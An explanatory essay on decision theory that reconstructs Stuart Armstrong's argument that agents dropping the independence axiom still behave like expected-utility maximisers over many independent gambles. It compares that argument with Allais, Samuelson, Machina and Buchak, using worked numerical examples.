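# Armstrong's Argument for Expected Utility Without the Independence Axiom

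## The independence axiom and the question Armstrong asked

The independence axiom is the most disputed assumption of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. Stuart Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that an agent which rejects the axiom will still act much like an expected-utility maximiser if it faces many separate gambles and judges them together. Armstrong did not extend this conclusion to an agent facing a rare, extreme choice.

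The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* covers the two main ways philosophers have defended expected utility. Representation theorems derive the theory from axioms about preference. Long-run arguments appeal to what happens when somebody gambles many times. Armstrong borrows from both, keeping three of the usual four axioms and using a long-run argument to make up for the missing one, independence.

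### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a process that yields outcomes with stated probabilities. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a job at a firm that may go bankrupt. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery whose single result has probability 1. Given two lotteries A and B, the mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives you A with probability p and B otherwise. In Armstrong's notation, A > B means the agent prefers A to B, and A = B means it is indifferent between them.

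In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for preferences over lotteries. Armstrong gives them as follows:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries: for every A and B, either A > B, A < B or A = B.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in circles: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.
- **Continuity.** If A > B > C, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one: there is a probability p with B = pA + (1 − p)C.
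- **Independence.** If A > B, then for every C and every t above 0 and up to 1, tA + (1 − t)C > tB + (1 − t)C.

Armstrong considers the first three "very solid" and independence the most controversial.

To see the case for independence, suppose you prefer A to B and must pick one of them before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get the one you picked. If it lands tails, you get C either way. Your choice makes a difference only on heads, so C should not affect it. In *Money pumping: the axiomatic approach* (2009), a later post, Armstrong describes the axiom as essentially permission to consider each lottery separately from the others.

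But someone who cares about the overall spread of results may prefer A because it is certain, and mixing it with C removes that certainty. *On The Independence Axiom*, a later LessWrong essay, also argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable.

### What the theorem proves

A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. If lottery A gives outcome o with probability A(o), then

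E[U; A] = Σ A(o) U(o), summing over all the outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem constructs these utilities from the agent's preferences, so "utility" here need not measure happiness or welfare. *VNM expected utility theory*, an explainer on LessWrong, warns against confusing this kind of utility with the utility of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

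A sketch of the construction shows what independence contributes. Suppose the best available outcome is a holiday and the worst is nothing, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. Dinner at a restaurant lies between them. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between dinner for certain and some chance of the holiday, say 60%. We then assign dinner a utility of 0.6.

Suppose a lottery gives a 20% chance of the holiday, a 50% chance of dinner and a 30% chance of nothing. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong uses a version of independence that covers indifference as well as strict preference. It implies that the dinner in this lottery can be replaced with its equivalent, a 60% chance of the holiday, without making the agent better or worse off. The total chance of the holiday is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery can be turned into some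 chance of the holiday in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the greater chance. Without independence, this replacement isn't justified, and the other three axioms give no reason to average utilities.

The theorem does not fix the unit or zero point of U. If U represents an agent's preferences, then so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank the same days as hotter or colder. The choice of unit and zero point makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but it matters for Armstrong's argument, for a reason given below.

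### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case in which people break the axiom. His gambles of 1953, as *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes them, began with a choice between $1 million for sure and a lottery offering a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, simplified the numbers in *The Allais Paradox* (2008), and his version is the one that Armstrong's readers argued about:

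- **1A:** $24,000 for certain. **1B:** a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.
- **2A:** a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing. **2B:** a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most prefer 2B to 2A. Both preferences are easy to understand. In the first choice, an extra $3,000 hardly seems worth any risk of going home with nothing. In the second, you will probably go home with nothing anyway, and a 33% chance of winning feels much like a 34% chance, so you may as well try for the bigger prize.

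But the second choice is equivalent to the first with only a 34% chance that the chosen lottery is played. Since 34% of 33/34 is 33%, lottery 2A is 0.34(1A) + 0.66(nothing), and 2B is 0.34(1B) + 0.66(nothing). Independence, with t = 0.34 and "nothing" in place of C, therefore requires anyone who prefers 1A to 1B to prefer 2A to 2B.

The algebra rules out every utility function at once. Write U(24), U(27) and U(0) for the utilities of the three outcomes. Preferring 1A to 1B means

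U(24) > (33/34)U(27) + (1/34)U(0), or, multiplying by 34, **34U(24) > 33U(27) + U(0)**.

Preferring 2B to 2A means

0.34U(24) + 0.66U(0) < 0.33U(27) + 0.67U(0), or, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 66U(0), **34U(24) < 33U(27) + U(0)**.

They cannot both be true. This holds however the agent values money, even if each extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Set U(0) = 0 and U(27) = 100. If U(24) is 98, the agent takes 1A (an expected utility of 98 against 97.06) and also 2A (33.32 against 33). If U(24) is 95, it takes 1B (95 against 97.06) and also 2B (32.3 against 33). As the agent becomes more cautious, it switches from B to A at the same point in both choices.

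One commenter under Armstrong's post noted that experimenters had not tested Yudkowsky's exact numbers. *Allais paradox*, an exercise on the University of British Columbia's mathematics site, reports results for a pair of choices with the same structure. In large experiments, most people prefer €3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of €4,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, about 70% prefer the 20% chance of €4,000 to the 25% chance of €3,000. The two majorities may not be the same people, but if one group answered both questions, more than a fifth of it must have given the pair of answers that violates independence.

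Another commenter tried to reconcile the common answers with the axiom. Someone who turns down a sure fortune and wins nothing will regret it for years, so that "nothing" is a worse outcome than the "nothing" of the second choice, where no sure thing was on offer. This works formally. With U(27) = 100 and U(24) = 95, the common pattern becomes consistent if the regret lowers utility by more than 70 units, which is a lot when the whole $27,000 is worth 100. Also, if a theorist may split outcomes this finely whenever people seem to break the axiom, it becomes hard to say what would count as breaking it.

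### Mean, spread and two kinds of independence

One can also take the common answers at face value, as coming from an agent that cares about risk itself. Describing such an agent requires two quantities, the mean and the standard deviation (SD) of a lottery. The mean is the probability-weighted average of the lottery's results; when the results are utilities, it is the expected utility. The SD measures how widely the results spread around the mean, in the same units, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. An even chance of 90 or 110 has a mean of 100 and an SD of 10. An even chance of 0 or 200 has the same mean and an SD of 100. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between these two lotteries if the numbers are utilities, but many people would not be.

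In the comments on his previous post, *Extreme risks: when not to use expected utility* (2009), Armstrong offered a simple rule for an agent that does mind the difference: score each lottery by its expected utility minus half its SD. If dollars stand in for utilities, the rule gives these scores for Yudkowsky's lotteries:

| Lottery | Mean | SD | Mean minus half the SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
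| 1B | $26,206 | $4,562 | $23,925 |
| 2A | $8,160 | $11,369 | $2,475 |
| 2B | $8,910 | $12,696 | $2,562 |

The rule picks 1A and then 2B, just as most people do. Yet there is nothing muddled about it. It gives every lottery a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and the number moves smoothly with the probabilities, so they are continuous as well. Independence is the only axiom it breaks. (Armstrong himself told a commenter that he did not count the Allais answers as rational, and added that he didn't need the independence axiom to say so.)

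Armstrong's replacement for independence compares the SD with the mean, so he has to fix the utility scale in advance. Otherwise, moving the zero of utility would change the comparison, even though it wouldn't change any choice an expected-utility maximiser makes. For example, adding 900 to every utility raises the mean of the even chance of 0 or 200 from 100 to 1,000 but leaves its SD at 100, so the SD falls from 100% of the mean to 10%.

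His proof also adds lotteries together, which is different from mixing them. In a mixture, chance decides which lottery you play, whereas in a sum you play both and add the results. Mixing the lottery on 0 or 200 with a copy of itself gives the same lottery, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 100. Adding two independent copies gives a total of 0, 200 or 400, with a mean of 200 and an SD of about 141. The independence axiom is about mixtures, and commenters on *Extreme risks* complained that Armstrong had conflated the two operations.

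The SD of 141 assumes that the two copies are statistically independent, so knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the other. If they always won or lost together, the total would be 0 or 400 and the SD would be 200. Statistical independence is unrelated to the independence axiom despite the shared name, and Armstrong's proof assumes statistical independence while dropping the axiom. One reader of *Expected utility without the independence axiom* thought the axiom it challenges was the one about probability, and asked why the proof then assumed uncorrelated lotteries. Armstrong replied that he hadn't realised he was using the word "independence" in both senses.

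### The posts of October and November 2009

Armstrong posted *Extreme risks* on 23 October 2009 and *Expected utility without the independence axiom* on 28 October, according to the October listing on GreaterWrong (2009), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. *Extreme risks* argued that averaging over many investments shrinks the risk until only the expected return matters, but that nobody will ever face enough planet-destroying risks for averaging to help with those. Armstrong concluded that decision theorists should replace the independence axiom with a weaker one that restores expected utility when there are many gambles. He supplied the weaker axiom in the second post, which restates only the first half of *Extreme risks*. By then he thought the earlier post so confusing that it deserved to be "staked through the heart."

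He turned next to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that together are certain to leave it worse off. *Money pumping*, which readers were discussing by 6 November, connects violations of particular axioms to particular kinds of pump. On 13 November, Armstrong published a post on arbitrage, which is profiting from inconsistent prices or preferences. He argued that even an agent unlikely to meet a money pump should use expected utility, because it is hard to run two decision theories side by side and keep checking which one applies. The series ended on 23 November with Armstrong's *In conclusion* (2009), which recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions but exempts one-off extreme events.

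The axioms also matter to people who study AI. If a trader can drain the resources of any agent that violates them, a capable AI might be expected to notice its losses and change its preferences until they satisfied the axioms. Researchers could then treat it as an expected-utility maximiser without knowing how it was built. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) criticises this reasoning but describes it as a moderately important part of the basic case that AI poses an existential risk. Armstrong's October argument is for a similar conclusion but doesn't involve a trader. It assumes only that an agent faces a great many gambles and cares about the total.

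## How the proof works

Armstrong replaces independence with two conditions that both compare a lottery with a guaranteed return. He writes c(μ) for a guaranteed return of μ, on a utility scale he fixes in advance.

- **Standard deviation bound.** For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every μ > 0, the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ and SD below δμ to c((1 − ε)μ).
- **Not risk loving.** If a lottery A has mean μ > 0, then A ≤ c(μ).

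The standard deviation bound is about lotteries that are nearly certain. Armstrong's example is a 99.999% chance of £1. If £1 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the SD is about 0.3% of the mean, and it would be odd to value this lottery at much less than £1 in hand. In the bound, ε is a limit on the discount the agent applies for risk, and δ is how small the SD must be, relative to the mean, to keep the discount below ε. If ε is 10%, there must be some δ such that the agent values every lottery within that limit at more than 90% of its mean. A very cautious agent can have a tiny δ, but the same δ has to work for a mean of 10 and a mean of 10 million. The proof needs a single δ because the total mean grows with the number of lotteries.

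An agent that is not risk loving never prefers a gamble to receiving its mean for certain. Armstrong thought this condition "can and maybe should be weakened."

An agent can meet both conditions and still care about the shape of a distribution, as long as shape matters little when the spread is small relative to the mean. One commenter compared an exponential distribution, which never goes below zero, with a normal distribution that has the same mean and SD but can produce losses. An agent that hates losses will prefer the exponential one. Armstrong replied that he had used the SD because it was simplest, and that other measures of spread would also be valid choices. He later described an agent that has utilities for outcomes but also cares about the shape of the distribution as having a "quasi-utility function".

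### One bet and fifty bets

A commenter under *Expected utility without the independence axiom* suggested a bet with an even chance of winning $2.50 or losing $1. The commenter wrote that the kind of agent Armstrong describes might refuse one such bet but accept fifty.

With dollars as utilities, the bet has a mean of 0.75 and an SD of 1.75. Suppose the agent scores lotteries by their mean minus half their SD, the rule that reproduced the Allais answers. This rule meets both conditions. The score never exceeds the mean, so the agent is not risk loving. A lottery with an SD below δμ scores more than (1 − δ/2)μ, so δ = 2ε satisfies the bound. For example, a lottery scores above 90% of its mean if its SD is below 20% of its mean.

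| Bets accepted | Total mean | Total SD | SD as a share of the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 233% | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.47 | 165% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 5.53 | 74% | 4.73 |
| 50 | 37.50 | 12.37 | 33% | 31.31 |
| 137 | 102.75 | 20.48 | 19.9% | 92.51 |

The agent refuses a single bet because it scores below 0, the score for walking away, but it accepts two. With fifty bets, the chance of an overall loss is only about 0.13%. The proof depends on the mean of the total growing in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

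### The proof, line by line

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse each of n statistically independent lotteries, all with the same mean β > 0 and standard deviations below some number K. Let Y be the sum of all n lotteries.

1. Means add, so Y has a mean of nβ.
2. The variance is the square of the SD, and the variances of statistically independent lotteries add. Each variance is below K², so the variance of Y is below nK² and its SD is below K√n.
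3. Choose any ε between 0 and 1, and take the δ that the standard deviation bound supplies. Once n is at least (K/δβ)², K√n is no more than δnβ. Y is then narrow enough for the bound to apply, and the agent prefers Y to c((1 − ε)nβ).
4. Now suppose the agent refuses more than εn of the lotteries. The rest have a total mean m, which is less than (1 − ε)nβ. Since the agent is not risk loving, it likes them no better than c(m). (If it refuses everything, it simply has c(0).)
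5. The sure return c(m) is worse than c((1 − ε)nβ), which is worse than Y. Refusing more than εn lotteries is therefore worse than accepting them all.

So the agent must accept at least a fraction 1 − ε of the lotteries, and ε can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

Step 5 assumes that a larger sure return is better than a smaller one. Armstrong doesn't state this premise, but it follows from the standard deviation bound. A sure return of μ has a standard deviation of zero, so the bound applies to it whatever δ is, and the agent must prefer c(μ) to c((1 − ε)μ) for every ε. Of the three axioms that Armstrong keeps, the chain of comparisons uses only transitivity.

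For the bet above, take ε = 10%, so that δ = 0.2. With K = 1.75 (strictly, slightly more), n must be at least (1.75/0.15)², or about 136.1, so the theorem guarantees 90% acceptance from n = 137. The full set of 137 bets scores 92.51, just above 90% of its mean. If the agent refused 14 of them, the other 123 would have a mean of 92.25, and their score could be no higher than that. Guaranteeing 99% acceptance takes 13,612 bets, about a hundred times as many.

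Yet this agent accepts every bet once at least two are on offer, so 137 bets are sufficient for 90% acceptance but far more than necessary. The proof is this loose because step 4 scores the smaller set at its full mean, without subtracting anything for risk. With risk included, 123 bets score about 82.5.

The number of bets needed also depends on the agent. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean refuses the bets unless it can take at least 22 of them, and the theorem guarantees 90% acceptance only when there are at least 2,178.

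Armstrong's result is close to the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results settles near its mean. His proof uses only the fact that the variances of independent lotteries add, so every lottery can have a different distribution. In the comments, he called the result "a poor man's version of the central limit theorem," but that theorem is about the bell-shaped curve that sums tend to form, which his proof doesn't need.

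His second theorem lets the means differ too, provided they all exceed some fixed β > 0. The total mean μ of the n lotteries is then more than nβ, so a total SD that is small relative to nβ is even smaller relative to μ, and the rest of the proof works as before. The agent must accept lotteries whose means add up to at least (1 − ε)μ.

This guarantee now applies to the total mean instead of the number of lotteries. Suppose 100 lotteries have means of 10 and another 100 have means of 0.1. The small ones contribute 10 to a total of 1,010, which is less than 1%. With ε = 1%, the agent could refuse all the small ones, which are half the lotteries on offer, and still satisfy the theorem.

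### A second rule: the lower of two draws

Mean minus half the SD is only one rule that meets the conditions. Economists and philosophers have given more attention to risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula. List a lottery's utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂ and so on. The lottery's value is then

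u₁ + Σ r(pⱼ)(uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), summing from j = 2,

where pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ. You start with the worst result and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a risk-averse agent has r(p) = p², so an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

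With this weighting, Buchak's rule values a lottery at the expected lower result of two independent draws, because p² is the probability that both draws reach a level that one draw reaches with probability p. For the bet of +2.5 or −1, both draws win a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower result is −1. The value is therefore 0.25 × 2.5 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.125, the same as under the SD rule. The two rules always agree on an even chance of two results, but they differ when bets are combined. Two bets are worth about 0.19 under Buchak's rule, and fifty are worth about 30.5.

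It also meets Armstrong's conditions. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the value of a lottery is its mean minus half the expected gap between two draws. This can't exceed the mean. The difference between two independent draws from a lottery with SD σ has an SD of √2σ, and the expected gap is no larger than that, so the value is at least μ − σ/√2, and δ = √2ε satisfies the bound. By this estimate, Armstrong's theorem guarantees 90% acceptance of the bet from n = 273.

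Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies the same rule to a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused the bet but said he would take a hundred of them. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$25, and the agent accepts any series of three or more. (A hundred are worth about $4,155 by the formula, more than the $4,004.56 that Thoma reports.) Thoma also cites a general result from Buchak's book that the value per gamble approaches the gamble's expected utility as the number of repetitions grows.

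### Choosing from menus

Armstrong's theorems cover only lotteries that have a positive mean and that the agent can accept or decline. Most decisions involve a choice between several risky options, and his proof extends to these with one small change.

Suppose the agent picks one lottery from each of n menus. An expected-utility maximiser would always pick the lottery with the highest mean. Let M be the total mean of those picks. Assume that each of these highest-mean lotteries has a mean above some β > 0 and an SD below K, and that their results are statistically independent. By steps 1 to 3, the agent prefers the highest-mean picks to c((1 − ε)M) when n is large enough. Any set of picks with a total mean of (1 − ε)M or less is no better than c((1 − ε)M), so the agent won't choose it. The agent therefore gives up less than a fraction ε of the expected utility it could have had. This argument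 needs "not risk loving" to apply to every mean, since a menu can include lotteries with negative means and Armstrong's version covers only positive ones. Both of the rules above satisfy this stronger version.

For example, suppose every menu offers a choice between the +2.5/−1 bet and a sure 0.5. An expected-utility maximiser takes the bet every time. An agent that subtracts half the SD takes the sure 0.5 every time if there are twelve menus or fewer. At twelve, the bets score 5.97 and the sure things score 6. With thirteen menus, the agent takes the bet every time, because the bets score 6.60 and the sure things score 6.5. Mixing bets and sure things is never best, because each additional bet adds less to the SD than the one before.

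Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* proves a sharper result for Buchak's rule with any continuous r. An agent that faces the same choice between two options often enough will prefer always taking the one with the higher mean to always taking the other. It will also prefer the higher-mean option in a single choice if enough other gambles follow. But if the means are equal, a risk-averse agent still prefers the safer option, however often it faces the choice. This is compatible with the menu version of Armstrong's theorem, since taking the safer option does not lower the agent's expected utility.

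### An agent that maximises the median

Armstrong returned to aggregation in *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), where he considered an agent that picks the policy with the highest median result. The median is the point in a distribution with half the probability on either side.

This agent can be risk loving. A 60% chance of 10, otherwise nothing, has a mean of 6 and a median of 10, so the agent would prefer it to a sure 9. Step 4 of the proof then fails, because a set of lotteries with a low mean can still have a high median.

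The agent's choices nevertheless move towards those of an expected-utility maximiser, because a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. If the agent accepts all n lotteries, the median of the total is at least nβ − K√n. If it refuses more than εn of them, the median is at most (1 − ε)nβ + K√n. Accepting all of them therefore gives the higher median once εnβ exceeds 2K√n, which it does for large n. So Armstrong's second condition can be weakened to allow an agent that loves risk, provided that the premium it puts on risk becomes small relative to the total.

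Armstrong tested the idea on seatbelts. Suppose each car journey without one carries a tiny chance of death, and that these chances add up to less than 50% over a lifetime. Wearing a seatbelt is a slight nuisance, so the policy with the best median is never to wear one. Armstrong called this ridiculous, but pointed out that people also cross roads, decide how close to walk to the edge of a tall building and make many other choices that could kill them. If the chances from all these choices added up to 1,000% (treating small probabilities as simply additive), the agent would take precautions in about 95% of cases. It would then behave much like an expected-utility maximiser, but would still accept a nearly 50% chance of dying. The distribution of the total never becomes narrow, because one death outweighs everything else in it. Armstrong argued that injuries, which are more common and can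 add up, would make the agent more cautious still.

### Machina's route from small changes

When a reader complained that the 2009 post had no references, Armstrong said the result was his own work but "might well have been done before." The economist Machina had already published a paper with almost the same title, *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), but its argument is quite different. Machina showed that the main concepts and results of expected utility analysis follow from smooth preferences, without independence.

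"Smooth" means that the value an agent puts on a lottery has a well-defined rate of change as the probabilities change. A smooth curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough, and Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains that smooth preferences work the same way. Near any given lottery F, the agent's valuation is approximately linear in the probabilities, like an expected-utility maximiser's. So the agent has a "local utility function" U(x; F), and it ranks very small changes to F by their effect on the expected value of U(x; F). The local utility function may be different near another lottery, which allows an agent to be cautious near a sure $24,000 and bolder when it will probably win nothing, as in the Allais choices.

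Machina's result applies to a single decision between options that are close together. Armstrong's applies to options as different as accepting and refusing a bet, but it requires many bets. Machina also derives utilities from the agent's preferences, while Armstrong uses one utility scale throughout.

Neither of the rules in the worked examples is smooth in Machina's sense when the agent starts from a sure thing. *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption* shows that smoothness implies "second-order" risk aversion, in which the penalty for risk shrinks faster than the stakes do. A smooth agent starting from certainty will therefore accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough. But an agent that subtracts half the SD will reject the +2.5/−1 bet however small the stakes. Even when the bet is divided by a thousand, its score is −0.000125. Buchak's rule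 with r(p) = p² gives the same answer.

If an agent already holds fifty bets like this one, a fifty-first adds 0.69 to its score under the SD rule. This is close to the bet's mean of 0.75, because one more bet hardly widens a distribution that is already wide.

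## What the proof assumes and where it fails

### Where the utility scale comes from

Armstrong's standard deviation bound requires a utility function, but without independence, an agent's preferences no longer supply one. Readers of *Expected utility without the independence axiom* objected to this. One asked, "What utility function?" Another asked why an agent's preferences should be related to a real-valued function of the world at all once an axiom is dropped.

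Armstrong agreed that he had to "decree a utility function ahead of time" and rewrote part of the post to say so. In the revised version, he assigns £1 a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of minus ten billion. A 99.999% chance of £1 then has a mean of about −100,000 and an SD of about 32 million. The same lottery was almost a sure thing when getting nothing had a utility of 0.

A commenter suggested fixing the scale by convention, with 0 for the worst possible outcome and 1 for the best. The proof can't use such a scale, because it needs totals that grow without limit. If each lottery has a mean of 0.01, the means of a hundred lotteries already add up to 1, the value of the best possible outcome.

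Armstrong's broader reply was that his results concern the "expected" part of expected utility, not the "utility" part. The utilities come from somewhere else, and the theorem shows how the agent must combine them with probabilities. This is useful for an agent with an obvious scale, such as a charity that counts the people it cures. But if all you know about an agent is its preferences, you can't use the theorem to work out what it will maximise.

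### When results do not add

The proof also assumes that the value of several results together is the sum of their separate values. Readers including Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, had questioned the use of sums in *Extreme risks*. He noted that the independence axiom is about weighing possible worlds against each other, not about combining events within one world. Armstrong promised a clearer post.

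The new proof distinguishes sums from mixtures but still requires values to add. In 2015, a commenter under *Median utility rather than mean?* objected that real decisions interact in much more complicated ways. Armstrong's 2009 proof requires simple addition, but he denied that his argument about medians did. He didn't know whether interactions would help or hurt that argument.

The utilities of separate gains may not add up the way dollars do. If two gains of $100 are worth exactly twice as much as one, then a single gain of $200 is also worth twice as much as a gain of $100, so utility must be proportional to money. Armstrong accepted this for small sums. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last can satisfy all four axioms and still turn down good bets, however many are offered.

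Samuelson proved this in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), in reply to the colleague who wanted a hundred bets but not one. He considered an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, this person would rather skip the hundredth. For them, a hundred tosses are therefore worse than 99, which are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson called his colleague's reasoning a fallacy of large numbers.

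Such an agent can refuse the +2.5/−1 bet no matter how many times it is offered. Suppose its utility for a gain of x dollars is −exp(−0.6x). Each bet multiplies its expected disutility by ½e^(−1.5) + ½e^(0.6), or about 1.023, so every additional bet lowers its expected utility. The table compares this agent with one that subtracts half the SD from the mean. The last column gives the sure amount that the exponential agent considers equivalent to the bets.

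| Bets | Mean | Chance of an overall loss | Mean minus half the SD | Value to the exponential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.75 | 50% | −$0.125 | −$0.04 |
| 10 | $7.50 | 5.5% | $4.73 | −$0.37 |
| 50 | $37.50 | 0.13% | $31.31 | −$1.86 |

The exponential agent would pay $1.86 to avoid fifty bets that together almost always make money. More than 99.9% of its expected disutility comes from the 0.13% of cases where it loses money overall. It cares about how many dollars it could lose, which grows with every bet. The standard deviation bound instead requires an agent to tolerate a larger spread whenever the mean is proportionally larger.

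If the scale is money, Armstrong's conditions are not weaker than independence, though he described them as "considerably weaker." Neither independence nor the standard deviation bound implies the other. The exponential agent satisfies independence, because it maximises expected utility, but it breaks the bound. As the number of bets grows, their combined SD shrinks towards 0% of their combined mean, yet the agent still gives them a negative value. The half-SD agent satisfies the bound but breaks independence.

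Armstrong's description is correct if the scale is the agent's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, since an expected-utility maximiser values every lottery at its mean on that scale. But on that scale the results of money bets don't add. To the exponential agent, winning $5 is worth only 22% more than winning $2.50.

Not all expected-utility maximisers behave like this one. In a footnote, Samuelson warned against applying his theorem too broadly, because someone who refuses a bet today might accept it when richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual." Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that an agent will accept a long enough series of well-behaved, favourable bets unless its utility falls exponentially or faster as losses mount. He considers exponential agents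 extraordinarily risk-averse. One of his examples would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

Wilkinson gives a different condition, but it is too broad. It uses absolute risk aversion, which measures how sharply a utility function curves at a given level of wealth. He states that repetition brings an agent into line with expected value whenever this measure strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. For the utility function −exp(−0.6x) − exp(−0.3x), the measure strictly falls with wealth, but the agent accepts up to 29 of the +2.5/−1 bets and refuses 30 or more, because the expected size of the first term grows by 2.3% with each bet.

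Whether people can go into debt also matters. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan 2024) considers only bets that can't push wealth below zero. A person with utility −1/W, where W is wealth, needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and at least $1,103 to accept a package of eleven. Anyone too poor to take one such bet should also refuse the package.

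Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, each a hundredth of the original size. Splitting a bet into smaller ones reduces the risk, but adding more bets of the same size doesn't. Even the exponential agent values a hundred bets of +$0.025 or −$0.01 at about 74 cents, close to their mean of 75 cents.

The results of successive gambles can also multiply. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a gambler who starts with £1 and can stake everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads triples the money and tails loses it all. Someone who maximises expected money takes the bet every time. After ten tosses, the mean is £57.67, but the gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049 and otherwise has nothing. The SD equals the mean after one toss and is 32 times the mean after ten, so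 repetition increases the spread relative to the mean.

*Weird Things About Money*, a LessWrong essay, contrasts this gambler with a Kelly bettor, who bets as if utility were the logarithm of wealth. With these odds, a Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of their money each time, so each toss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.75. The logarithms of these factors add from toss to toss, so Armstrong's proof can apply to bets like these if outcomes are measured by the logarithm of wealth, but not if they are measured in money.

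### Correlated results and dominant gambles

Variances add only when results are uncorrelated. If every pair of +2.5/−1 bets has correlation ρ, the SD of n bets is

1.75 √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

For large n, this is close to 1.75n√ρ, so the SD now grows in proportion to the number of bets, as the mean does. If ρ is above about 0.73, the half-SD agent refuses the bets however many it is offered. In the extreme case, which Zhao describes for Samuelson's bet, a single coin toss settles all hundred bets at once. The agent then either gains $20,000 or loses $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would want that.

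A much smaller correlation is enough to remove the theorem's guarantee. The theorem guarantees that this agent accepts 90% of the bets only if the SD of the total falls below 20% of the mean, which never happens once ρ exceeds about 0.0073. The agent may still accept bets at much higher correlations. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes all fifty, although they score only 22.5 instead of 31.3. Armstrong said he hoped to explore non-independent lotteries in later posts.

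The proof also requires a limit K on the SD of each lottery. Without one, a single gamble can outweigh all the others. Zhao gives the example of an agent who otherwise makes ordinary decisions but must choose once between an even chance of saving a million people and the certainty of saving 400,000. The half-SD agent picks the certain option if this is its only choice, and switches to the gamble only if its other, independent risks have a combined SD above 525,000 lives. If each of those risks had an SD of 1.75 lives, the agent would need about 90 billion of them.

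In a comment on Schwarz's post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss pointed out that the law of large numbers is about averages, while an agent cares about totals. As a fair coin is tossed more times, the average result tends to get closer to its mean, but the total tends to get further from its own. Pruss has also constructed a series of independent gambles, each with a positive mean, that almost surely loses an unlimited amount in the long run. Armstrong's theorem excludes such a series by requiring every mean to exceed some fixed β and every SD to stay below K.

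### Why judge the decisions together?

Armstrong wrote that, having rejected independence, "we must now consider the lotteries when taken as a whole." But people usually face gambles one at a time, and an agent who judges each bet separately could satisfy both of his conditions and still refuse all fifty.

Suppose the half-SD agent gets one +2.5/−1 bet a day for fifty days and learns each result immediately. Decision theorists discuss two ways of planning for this. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, so it takes all fifty bets. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and works backwards. It predicts that it will refuse the single bet left on the last day, so it treats day 49 as the last day and refuses then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so it takes no bets, although at the start it wanted the whole series.

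In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma argues that defenders of Buchak's theory should judge bets together. Many critics of expected utility already endorse resolute choice, because sophisticated agents who break the axioms can end up paying to restrict their own later choices. Thoma adds a principle from the philosopher James Joyce that a decision about a small part of your life is rational only if you have good reason to think you would make the same decision after considering everything. For a resolute agent, that includes all the risky choices still to come. Thoma concludes that such an agent should treat small gambles roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would, though she calls it speculation to extend the argument from repeated gambles to a lifetime of varied ones.

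Her example is a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train that may arrive late or leave time for coffee. If the utilities match Samuelson's bet, a commuter who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² cycles when planning two journeys together and takes the train when planning three. The commuter also takes the train when planning two journeys together with lunch at a risky restaurant, even though the lunch has nothing to do with the commute.

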